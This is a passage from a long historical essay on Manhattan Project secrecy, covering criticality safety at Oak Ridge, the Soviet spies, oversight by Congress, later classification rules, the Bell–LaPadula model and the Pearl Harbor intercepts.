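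At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode. Feynman said the question alarmed the workers, and the Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms, and that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once. They did not know that the figure applied to metal, not to a solution in water.

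When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. The reaction keeps going if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. The neutrons start out fast, and fast neutrons are fairly unlikely to split the uranium-235 nuclei they pass. Water slows them quickly because they collide with hydrogen nuclei of almost exactly their own mass. Slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, so a much smaller amount can sustain a reaction. A uranium solution that sustains a reaction can release enough radiation to kill people nearby, though it does not explode like a bomb.

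Feynman said that water reduced the dangerous amount to less than a tenth, then corrected himself to a hundredth. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 metal sustains a reaction at about 46 kilograms, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* records a June 1958 accident at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, that involved only 2.5 kilograms in 56 liters of water. That is about an eighteenth of the amount for bare metal and an eighth of the 20 kilograms the Army had in mind. The accident does not establish the minimum, so it cannot show whether Feynman's fraction was right, but it confirms that staying below the Army's figure did not ensure safety.

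Los Alamos had direct experience of the effect because its physicists had built a reactor, the "water boiler," that deliberately used an arrangement Oak Ridge could have created by accident in a storage tank. *Foreword* (2021), the introduction to a set of papers on the wartime laboratory, notes that the reactor, which began operating in 1944, was the first to use a solution and the first to use enriched uranium.

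One part of the organization had passed on a number without the conditions under which it held. This was arguably worse than telling Oak Ridge nothing, because officials with no figure at all might have asked for one. Giving a senior officer access did not help either. Kenneth Nichols, the colonel who supervised Oak Ridge and Hanford, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* that he stayed out of bomb design but could be fully informed whenever he visited Los Alamos, about every three months. He could have asked about water, but only if he already suspected that it mattered.

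After Segrè's report, Oppenheimer telegraphed him to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would accumulate. At Los Alamos, Christy's group calculated safe limits for solutions, and Feynman's did so for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to present the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation even worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had seen many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through walls, so the boxes could be dangerous together even if each room looked safe on its own.

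Before a meeting with managers and engineers at the Oak Ridge plant, a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to say what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules they did not understand. He added, as Oppenheimer had instructed, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless Oak Ridge was fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

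Feynman then explained that slow neutrons were more effective than fast ones, that cadmium absorbed neutrons, and that putting too much material together was dangerous. The company set up small groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plant that would handle the purified uranium.

A few months later the engineers showed Feynman the blueprints for the new plant. They had tried to design it so that one stuck valve could never cause a dangerous accumulation. Feynman could not read the symbols, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting them to say that it was a window. The engineers traced the pipes back and forth and told him he was right, there was a problem. Feynman got the credit, but the engineers had found the flaw. Rules drawn up for the old plant would not have covered that valve, but the engineers could find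 the problem because they knew what the design had to prevent.

### How well the safety story holds up

Feynman claimed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention. Later histories of criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, support the claim that there was a danger but describe secrecy as only part of the cause.

In a short history reprinted in the Los Alamos training manual *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), Hugh Paxton says that designers of the wartime plants had to work without guidance on criticality safety because the necessary experiments could not begin until enriched uranium and plutonium were available. More openness could not have given Oak Ridge measurements that did not exist, but Los Alamos could have shared much earlier the basic principle that water makes a small quantity of such material dangerous. Feynman said that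 everything he explained at the meeting was elementary at Los Alamos.

Feynman's visit was at most the beginning of the solution. Paxton does not mention it, and the systematic work at Oak Ridge began later. The physicist Dixon Callihan started to study the problem for the gaseous diffusion process in late 1945, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*. In early 1946, an Oak Ridge team that included Callihan went to Los Alamos to run experiments simulating accumulations of uranium in the plant.

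Hanford also lacked real limits at first, but Paxton says that the generous design of its fuel-processing plant let the staff operate cautiously until they had them. A wide enough margin can protect people who do not understand the hazard, provided that whoever sets the margin understands it. At Oak Ridge, the officers who believed they had such a margin did not know about the effect of water.

Feynman's argument against rules without reasons later became close to official doctrine. In a 1972 paper in the same manual, Paxton calls attempts to control safety details from a distance misguided. He argues that such rules make workers less alert, because workers assume somebody else is looking after them, and that inflexible rules produce awkward procedures that tempt people to improvise. This is an experienced specialist's judgment, but Paxton does not compare plants run in the two ways.

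Understanding the physics did not always prevent accidents either. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes four accidents at Los Alamos between July 1945 and May 1946, involving people who knew the physics as well as anyone. In August 1945, a researcher working alone stacked bricks of tungsten carbide, which reflect neutrons, around a plutonium sphere, and the resulting burst of radiation killed him. In May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was showing a colleague how to conduct a similar experiment with beryllium shells when the upper shell slipped. The burst exposed eight people to radiation, and Slotin died.

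Malenfant blames managers who had failed to require effective controls and proper procedures, and he suggests that familiarity had led people to take the hazard too lightly. But he ranks the operators' experience and diligence first among the things that improve safety, and warns against letting rules become an end in themselves. The engineers at Oak Ridge needed an explanation because they were designing for situations nobody had foreseen, whereas Slotin was repeating a task whose danger everybody in the room already understood, so he needed a rule, such as a ban on assembling the parts by hand.

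### The operators who beat the scientists

The hardest case for Feynman's view of context also comes from Oak Ridge. The Y-12 plant separated uranium in 1,152 machines called calutrons. Each used a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 curved more sharply, so it could be collected separately. About 10,000 young women ran the controls, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, and many had just left high school. Moore's National Archives article, also titled *The Calutron Girls*, describes an operator sitting on a wooden stool for eight hours, adjusting knobs and switches to keep a needle within a narrow range.

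The women who operated the calutrons did not know they were enriching uranium. Nichols recalled telling employees several cover stories, including one about a catalyst that would let bombers fly farther on their gasoline. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes his account of a contest between these operators and a team of scientists. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the calutron, had his own team start up each new unit before handing it over to the women. Nichols told him the women were producing more than his PhDs, and when they checked, Nichols was right. Lawrence said the scientists had not been trying, so Nichols proposed a contest, which the women won.

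Nichols's explanation was that the women "were trained like soldiers," while the scientists could not resist investigating even minor movements of the dials. Lantero (2018) says in the Energy Department article *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* that the women alerted their supervisors when something went wrong and had a better touch with the controls. The scientists, like Frankel with his arctangents, understood the equipment well enough to find it interesting.

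None of these accounts records how long the contest lasted, how many machines each side ran or how much uranium either produced. They also disagree on where the scientists worked. Moore places them at Berkeley, while Nichols writes that Lawrence's people started up units at the plant. If Nichols is right, the figures that prompted the contest may have been unfair to the scientists, since new equipment usually gives the most trouble.

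The two groups in the contest also differed in much more than what they knew about the work. The women had been trained specifically for the job and did it every day. Recruiters had looked for young women from rural backgrounds whom they considered "easy to instruct," according to The Daily Beast's *The Girls of the Manhattan Project*. To measure how secrecy itself affected production, Lawrence would have needed a third group, chosen and trained like the operators but told what they were making.

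The women who operated the calutrons also had some sense of purpose. Their employers told them that the work would help win the war, and many had friends or relatives fighting in it. If Feynman is right that the soldiers at Los Alamos had heard nothing, they had not been told even that much, and his lecture excited them partly because they learned they were "fighting a war." Telling the calutron operators that their work would help the war effort gave away almost nothing the Army needed to keep secret.

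The contest measured how well each side ran an existing method over a short period, so it could not capture improvements that better-informed operators might have suggested. Workers at Y-12 also had reason not to suggest any, since several women said colleagues had disappeared from their jobs, often after being too curious about the work. The scientists' investigations counted as lost production, although finding out why a dial moved might have helped every later shift.

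### Which tasks need context

The plant's designers made it possible for an operator to run a calutron without understanding it. A needle showed her when something was wrong, and she could call a nearby supervisor for help. The tanks of uranium solution, however, looked the same whether or not they had passed the danger point, and nobody in the building knew enough to help. Even workers doing simple jobs around the tanks therefore needed an explanation of the danger.

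The effect of telling workers more also depends on how free they are to change their methods. The calutron operators had little such freedom, and a good operator did much the same thing every day. The soldiers who worked with punched cards could reorder the work, add decks and decide what to recalculate. When workers have that freedom, an employer who leaves them uninformed loses whatever improvements they would have found. These losses are hard to notice because a supervisor sees only the work that gets done.

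Research also creates needs that nobody can state in advance. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman's employers at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about the bomb from each group in turn. When one group explained its work, he asked why they didn't do it another way, and by his account this solved in half an hour a problem they had worked on for three months. But people remember stories like this because they are unusual, and Feynman reported only one such success from the several groups he visited.

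The risk of telling workers more varied as much as the benefit. If each informed person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking, briefing twenty machine operators adds about a 2 percent chance of a leak, and these operators lived behind fences and had their mail censored. Briefing 10,000 calutron operators, who could go home to the surrounding towns, would make a leak almost certain. The explanation at Oak Ridge was less risky than the colonel feared. Enrico Fermi had won the Nobel Prize in 1938 for work that included slow neutrons, so German physicists already knew the principle. Feynman's audience did learn that their product could sustain a chain reaction, but the plant's senior staff already knew they were separating uranium.

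Some people may deserve to know the purpose of their work even if knowing doesn't improve their output. Feynman joined the project because his colleague Robert Wilson broke the rules and told him the secret, confident that he would then want to take part. Feynman refused at first and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes of thinking about Hitler getting the bomb first, he changed his mind, and he started work that afternoon. Ruth Huddleston, a calutron operator, learned what she had been making only after the bombing of Hiroshima. She later said she was glad to have helped end the war, "but I kept thinking I had a part in killing those people."

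## Whether the division delayed the bomb and whether it kept the secret

The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee on 10 December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by at least 18 months. Szilard had been involved from the beginning. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an Energy Department profile, says he helped Albert Einstein draft the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb, and later worked with Fermi in Chicago on the first chain reaction.

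### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard said American scientists should have known by the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235, which he called light uranium, for bombs. He testified that they missed this because "the two two's were in a different compartment" and nobody could put them together.

*Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Leviero's New York Times report on the hearing, describes Szilard's account of the British work. Szilard said that British scientists, who were free to compare their findings, combined them and sent their conclusion to the US government in the middle of 1941. He credited Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Franz Simon, refugees whom he had urged to leave Hitler's Germany. Without them, he said, the Americans might have missed the idea, as the Germans had. He also said that if the Americans had reached the British conclusion in the fall of 1940, they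 would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944. When Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado asked for a date, Szilard's best guess was the spring of 1944.

These dates support a delay of nine months rather than 18, from October 1940 to the arrival of the British conclusion in July 1941. If the Americans had reached that conclusion in October 1940 and every later step had taken as long as it did, the bomb they first dropped in August 1945 would have been ready in November 1944. That is six months before Germany surrendered, but too late for the invasion. Szilard's date of spring 1944 requires about six more months of delay, and his testimony does not identify where the project lost them.

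Groves cannot have caused the failure of 1940, because he did not take command until September 1942. The civilian National Defense Research Committee set the rules in force in the fall of 1940, and they were only a few months old. But newspapers blamed "unnecessary Army secrecy," and Szilard encouraged this. He told the senators that the scientists had kept secrecy voluntarily until 1942, when the Army came in and compartmentalized the data. By that account, compartmentalization started too late to have hidden anything in 1940.

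The earlier civilian restrictions may still have done harm. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the government's uranium committee excluded foreign-born members for security reasons. This shut out Szilard, Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew the subject well and had pressed hard for action. But the exclusion was a judgment about whom to trust, so dropping need-to-know would not have put them on the committee.

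It is also doubtful that both halves of the reasoning existed in America in 1940. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, lists the large-scale separation of uranium-235 among the open questions of June 1940. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, says that scientists had tried six or seven methods by the summer of 1941 without a definitive result. Scientists therefore had no proof to share that separation would work.

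The British mainly had a calculation. In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls worked out that a surprisingly small amount of pure uranium-235 would explode, which made even a very expensive separation plant look worthwhile. Britain set up the MAUD Committee to study the idea, and Atomic Archive reports that the committee's draft reached Bush and Conant in July 1941. American physicists could have done the same calculation without seeing anyone's secrets. But much of their effort, including Szilard's own at Columbia, was going into a reactor that used slow neutrons and ordinary uranium, so few of them were asking how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

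The British also worked under more restrictions than Szilard suggested. Frisch and Peierls were officially enemy aliens, and Britain at first kept them off the committee studying their idea.

### Hesitation, decisions and factories

The British report did not lead to immediate action in Washington. By Goldberg's account, Bush had done little about uranium for almost a year after it came under his control in 1940. Opinion was divided on whether a bomb was possible, and Conant urged him to save money and people for radar and other projects likely to help in the current war. In April 1941 Bush asked for a review by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee recommended $350,000 and six more months of research, and in July it made much the same recommendation.

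In October 1941 Bush asked the committee a narrower question, whether engineers could build a bomb. It answered that with enough effort a bomb was virtually certain within several years, at a cost of $133 million. Bush then reorganized the program in December 1941. That was 14 months after October 1940, which is closer to Szilard's figure, but Bush already had the British conclusion for the last five of those months.

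The Army made little visible progress over the summer of 1942, so Bush asked for a more aggressive officer and got Groves. By the end of the year Groves had decided to build full-size factories without the usual pilot plants, to make plutonium at a separate site and to create Los Alamos.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the committee, told an Army captain to get Groves a transcript of Szilard's testimony in case he wanted to rebut it. In his 1965 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves gave an explanation for the slow start that was unrelated to secrecy. Asked who had made the major decisions before he arrived, he said "nobody," because the work was run by a committee and by academics who could always wait until tomorrow. On his first visit to Chicago, he found scientists considering four or five ways of cooling a reactor, and within an hour he struck out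 all but two. He recalled favoring helium. Engineers at DuPont, the company that built Hanford, later went back to water, so a quick decision was not always the right one.

Neither man was a neutral witness. Groves called Szilard "a distinct menace to our success," and Szilard had wanted scientists to run the project. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, what he and Szilard had discussed two years earlier. The page's editor explains that if Szilard had mentioned any secret information, he could have been charged under the Espionage Act.

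Goldberg's chronology fits Groves's explanation better than Szilard's, because much of the lost time passed while Bush already had the main arguments but was not yet convinced. Szilard could have answered that Bush would have been convinced sooner if the refugees had sat on the committee and all the groups had been able to pool their results. That is plausible, but it makes secrecy only one of several causes of the delay.

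After 1942, progress depended largely on the supply of bomb material. According to Goldberg, the Hiroshima bomb used all the uranium-235 that the plants had separated by then. The barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant proved unsatisfactory, and Groves replaced it after factories had begun producing it. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium and had to reorganize around a much harder one. Freer discussion might have shortened some of this work, but the project would still have needed the factories.

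Other insiders agreed with Szilard that compartmentalization had delayed the work, though they did not endorse his figure. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that many of the British who arrived in late 1942 thought it already made efficient work impossible. The physicist James Franck said in September 1945 that the Army had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be," but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. His view is more credible because he was conceding a point to people he disagreed with. Szilard once remarked that compartmentalization had not been very successful because important matters gradually leaked through. If so, it harmed the work less than he told the Senate, and it also did less for security.

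The division therefore probably caused some delay. But by Szilard's own dates, missing the conclusion delayed the work by about nine months at most, and compartments were probably not the main reason Americans missed it.

### What the leak figures measure

The Manhattan District's official history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) calls the espionage cases confirmed, but the history does not. Investigators did not definitely trace any sabotage to enemy agents. When someone drove nails through power cables at the gaseous diffusion plant, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

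Since roughly half a million people worked on the project, 1,500 cases come to about three for every thousand workers. That rate is only a rough guide, because it leaves out leaks nobody noticed and includes some by people who never worked on the project. In 1943, for instance, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the terrible energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

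Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been careless. Compartmentalization should have made such leaks less damaging, but there is no way to confirm this from the official count, which doesn't include how much each leak revealed.

Some of the most revealing slips came from people outside the compartments. In late 1943 several newspapers quoted the head of Tennessee's military draft as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works, the official name for Oak Ridge, was making a weapon that might end the war. Censors had the story withdrawn before it spread far. Groves complains, in a passage of his memoir posted by Isegoria, that a congressman mentioned Hanford's importance in a debate and that a newspaper reprinted the remark from the Congressional Record.

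### What Germany and Japan learned

American investigators found no sign that Germany or Japan had penetrated the project. In early 1944, the committee overseeing it reported "suspicious indications" but no Axis espionage. The project came closest to an enemy attack on 10 March 1945, when a Japanese balloon carrying bombs, one of many that drifted across the Pacific, hit a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford, though nothing suggests that anyone had aimed it there.

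The bomb surprised both Germany and Japan. Britain secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard about Hiroshima, and several of them at first refused to believe it. Japan sent its leading nuclear physicist, Yoshio Nishina, to the ruins to find out what had happened. At Szilard's hearing, senators who defended the Army cited Germany's amazement as evidence that the Army's security had worked.

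Compartmentalization was only partly responsible for this. Germany and Japan did not know that a huge bomb program existed, and almost any scientist at Los Alamos could have told them in one sentence. Press censorship probably did more, although it carried a risk. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium or plutonium, and so revealed to thousands of people what the government was worried about. Groves had feared that such a request might do more harm than good.

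German overconfidence also helped keep the secret. Goldberg explains that German scientists had decided they could not finish a bomb in time for the war, and found it inconceivable that anyone else could. People who believe this have little reason to send spies or take rumors seriously.

The lack of published research could also give the secret away. According to Goldberg, many scientists outside the program later said they had realized something was going on when papers on nuclear physics suddenly stopped appearing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the same gap and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942.

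### The Soviet spies

The project's most serious leaks were to the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. By February 1943 American agents knew that Communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. In early 1944 a Soviet agent with engineering training recruited several employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and he obtained considerable technical information before the FBI found out in April. The Army sent one of the dismissed Chicago employees, a reserve officer, to northern Canada. Security officers later found highly classified papers in his baggage.

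These successes made the investigators too confident. At least four spies went undetected throughout the war. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the official history which says that prompt action in each case had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information. TIME reported in late 1945 that news of the bomb seemed to have surprised the Russians.

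| Spy | Job | What the job let him see | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist with the British team, in New York from late 1943 and at Los Alamos from August 1944 | The theory of gaseous diffusion, then the design of the plutonium bomb | Reports on diffusion and a detailed description of the bomb |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos from early 1944, aged 18 when he arrived | Experiments on squeezing the bomb's core | An account of the laboratory and of the method for squeezing the core |
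| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos from August 1944 | A workshop that made molds for the bomb's explosive charges | Rough sketches of the molds, and what he had picked up about the bomb |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety specialist at Oak Ridge from 1944, then at Dayton, Ohio | Many buildings at Oak Ridge, and the production of polonium for the bomb's trigger | Reports on the production of bomb materials, known mainly from later Russian accounts |

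The spies with more access generally gave away more valuable information. Greenglass, an Army machinist, is the best evidence for compartmentalization. The Army had kept the purpose of his work from him. He testified that he first learned he was working on an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet agent. Even then, he could not supply the physics, and his sketches were crude.

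Compartmentalization cannot keep a secret from a spy who needs it for his work. Fuchs worked on the calculations for the plutonium bomb, so he had to know how it was supposed to work. Even under the strictest need-to-know rule, he would have had most of what he passed on. He could also attend the laboratory's colloquium, and he arrived at Los Alamos already knowing about gaseous diffusion from his previous post. Closing the colloquium, as Groves might have preferred, would have been a loss to every honest scientist who attended, and Fuchs would still have known the design he was helping to produce.

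Only the clearance system could have stopped someone in Fuchs's position, and the project had knowingly loosened it. Groves said speed was paramount in every security decision, including whom to clear. He judged Oppenheimer loyal and essential, and in July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay," although the security officer who had investigated Oppenheimer suspected continuing Communist connections. The Americans largely relied on British assurances about Fuchs.

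Another weakness of compartmentalization is that some jobs can give people wide access without senior rank. Koval's work as a safety specialist let him cross boundaries that stopped most other employees, because he had to go wherever there was a hazard. Couriers, repair crews and filing clerks may have similarly wide access.

Having spies at several sites also let the Soviet Union undo some of the division. In Moscow, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet program, could compare reports on uranium separation, reactors and bomb design, which few people inside the American project were allowed to do. He could also check Fuchs's account of the plutonium bomb against Hall's. The two accounts were independent, since neither man knew the other was spying.

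The date of Fuchs's first disclosures affects how much they could have helped. He first delivered what he had learned about the bomb before June 1945, the date given by the National Counterintelligence Center. In 1950 he pleaded guilty to charges that included passing information in Birmingham, England, in 1943, in New York before August 1944, and in Boston in February 1945.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months, as long as the delay that Szilard had blamed on secrecy. The historian David Holloway later estimated the gain at one to two years. These estimates, like Szilard's, depend on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium,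 which it was short of, and build reactors. Soviet scientists also repeated much of the work to make sure that the spies' reports were not a trick. The most encouraging fact, that a bomb was possible, was public knowledge after August 1945.

Nobody knows how much more the Soviet Union would have learned if every worker at Oak Ridge and Hanford had known the whole plan. Its spies would have had many more potential recruits with valuable information. But two well-placed physicists at Los Alamos were enough to give away important secrets.

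### Congress and the vice president

Groves's rule that nobody got access by rank alone also kept out the people whose job was to supervise the project. Bush had moved the work into the Army's budget partly to avoid asking Congress for money. By December 1942 Groves had committed more than half a billion dollars, nearly four times the estimate of a year earlier, and the final cost was over $2 billion. Project leaders did not brief anyone in Congress until February 1944.

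The few members of Congress who asked questions were doing ordinary oversight. Representative Albert Engel, who had heard rumors of extravagance and waste, threatened to fight the budget in 1945. War Department officials had already talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge in late 1943. When he and four colleagues did visit, Groves and Nichols guided them around for two days, and they came back convinced that the government had spent the money well. They may have been right, but they had no independent expert to ask and no earlier accounts to compare. No senators toured a plant until after the war.

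Fear of leaks was a reasonable ground for keeping hundreds of legislators uninformed, as the remark about Hanford shows, but a weaker one for telling none of them until 1944. The seven leaders who were told that year kept the secret, so a small group could probably have supervised the spending from the start.

Oversight within the executive branch was also thin. Groves said he did not know whether President Roosevelt ever asked about the project. As far as he knew, the only channel was Bush, who saw Roosevelt occasionally and sometimes spoke to his aide Harry Hopkins.

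As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. In 1943 Stimson asked him not to investigate Hanford, and Truman agreed. He became vice president in January 1945, but Roosevelt still did not tell him about the bomb. Stimson mentioned a new explosive of enormous power on the evening of 12 April, just after Truman had taken the oath as president. He and Groves gave Truman a full briefing on 25 April, less than fifteen weeks before the attack on Hiroshima.

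Under a literal reading of need-to-know, excluding Truman was correct, since a vice president had no part in building or using the bomb. But the Constitution also made him next in line to a president who was visibly ill. When Roosevelt died, Truman had to learn about the weapon from the officials who had built it, while they were preparing to use it.

The effects on oversight outlasted the war. Two days after Szilard testified, the physicist Clarke Williams appeared before the same Senate committee, which was considering whether international inspectors could stop other countries from secretly making bombs. Leviero reported that Williams thought an effective system was possible, but said the project had isolated its scientists so completely that no one person was qualified to judge whether inspection would work.

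## Cold War rules for compartments, and two studies of failure

In August 1946, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which set up one program to encourage private research and another to control scientific and technical information. According to Quist, the act moved responsibility for atomic energy from the Army to a board of five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission, but kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. Congress gave the protected information the legal name Restricted Data.

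### Three kinds of permanent compartment

Restricted Data covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to generate power. It is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it, whereas other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Under a 1954 revision, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the Commission had to review the category continuously and release whatever could be published without undue risk. Information stayed secret if officials did nothing, so the burden fell on anyone who wanted to share it.

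The 1954 act also created a second category, later named Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret. It mostly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, including how many there are and where the armed forces keep them.

Intelligence agencies built compartments of their own. Sensitive compartmented information comes from intelligence sources and methods, or describes them, and only people admitted to its control system may read it. The practice grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, and during the Cold War agencies added compartments for photographs from spy planes and satellites. They organized many of these compartments by source rather than by subject because the source is often worth more than any one report. A decoded message about a grain shipment may be trivial, but leaking it would reveal that someone can read the code. But an analyst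 who studies one country may need admission to several systems to see everything about it.

A special access program protects a particular project, such as a new weapon, with stricter controls than its classification level normally requires. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Under the 2009 order on classified information, only a few senior officials can create such a program, and only if the threat is exceptional and the ordinary rules are not enough. Congress has more access than it did in 1944. Since 1987 the Defense Department has had to report on these programs to the congressional defense committees, although the secretary can restrict the most sensitive details to the committees' leaders.

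### Need-to-know for computers

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share the same computer, which required stating the rules precisely enough for software to enforce them. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, did this in a series of reports that began in 1973.

In the Bell–LaPadula model, every reader and every document has a label with two parts, a level and a set of compartments. If the reader's label is (Lᵣ, Cᵣ) and the document's is (L_d, C_d), the reader may open the document only if

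Lᵣ ≥ L_d and C_d ⊆ Cᵣ.

To read a document, a person must have a clearance level at least as high as the document's classification and access to every compartment the document belongs to.

Suppose the navy that employs Ruth, the invented pump engineer, produces a report on how far pump noise carries along its submarines' patrol routes. The report's label is (Secret, {pumps, routes}). A sonar officer with the label (Secret, {pumps, routes, sonar}) can open it, because her level equals the report's and her set contains both of its compartments. Ruth's label is (Top Secret, {pumps}). Her level is higher than the report's, but her set lacks "routes," so the computer blocks her access.

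The model also keeps a list of who may open each file, so a person needs both a matching label and a place on the list. Someone still has to decide who belongs in each compartment and on each list. The software can apply those decisions consistently, but it cannot check whether they were right.

Under a second rule, a program with access to a document may write only to files whose labels are at least as restrictive as the document's. Without this rule, the sonar officer could copy the report into a file that Ruth can open, either by mistake or by running a trusted program in which an enemy had hidden a copying instruction.

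Together, the two rules make a conclusion harder to share than the facts behind it. A paper that combines material from two compartments belongs to both, so only people admitted to both can read it. Suppose 1,000 people hold the necessary clearance, each compartment admits 200 of them, and admission to one is unrelated to admission to another. About 40 people could read a paper based on two compartments, 8 could read one based on three, and 1 or 2 could read one based on four. The memberships of real compartments overlap more than this, but an analyst who makes an important connection may still be unable to share it with the people who supplied the facts. Bell and LaPadula allowed for trusted programs that are exempt from the writing rule. An organization can also have a trusted person prepare a version without the sensitive details, but that person has to realize who could use it.

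Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stated a more general rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They cited the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse.

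Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it, partly because people soon notice a mistaken refusal. A program that lacks a permission it needs stops working, and its user complains. This makes mistakes in applying least privilege easier to correct than mistakes in applying need-to-know, because a person who lacks a fact he needs often carries on without realizing it is missing.

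### Who read the Japanese messages

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 killed 2,403 people, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history. By then American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for more than a year. Station HYPO's *Foot Notes* (2018) dates the first two translations to 27 September 1940. Officials called these decoded messages Magic and the Japanese cipher machine Purple.

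The offices of only ten people could read Magic, the decrypted Japanese messages, according to Inside Science's *Decrypting the Japanese Cipher Couldn't Prevent Pearl Harbor* (2016). The readers included President Roosevelt, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, and the most senior officers of both services. Couriers carried the messages in locked pouches and took them away afterwards, so readers could not compare new messages with earlier ones.

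Outside Washington, the British received a copy of the Purple machine in January 1941 and the US Navy had one in the Philippines, but Hawaii had none. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet there, asked in February 1941 for a clear ruling on who had to keep him informed. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, replied that naval intelligence knew its responsibilities. Kimmel and Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, received summaries of some messages in the first half of the year, but Washington withheld the critical ones that autumn. General Marshall, who was on the list of readers, later swore that he had believed Hawaii was receiving some of the intercepts.

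A codebreaking history reproduced in ibiblio's *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* gives Washington's reasons for withholding Magic. Officials assumed there were spies among the thousands of Japanese citizens on Oahu, where the fleet was based. They also feared the Japanese might read American radio messages repeating the contents of Magic. The author, who had inside knowledge of the Army's codebreaking, thought the second fear was mistaken because both services had codes strong enough to send all the important messages safely.

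The secret was worth protecting. In a 1944 letter quoted in the same history, Marshall credited broken codes with putting American ships in the right place for the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway. He also wrote that the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one. The incident shows that the Americans could easily lose a source, and that people can damage a secret because nobody has told them to be careful of it.

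### Wohlstetter's signals and noise

The most influential study of the failure is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the policy research institute RAND. She drew heavily on the 39 volumes that a joint committee of Congress published in 1946. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to what an enemy is about to do, and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading material around it.

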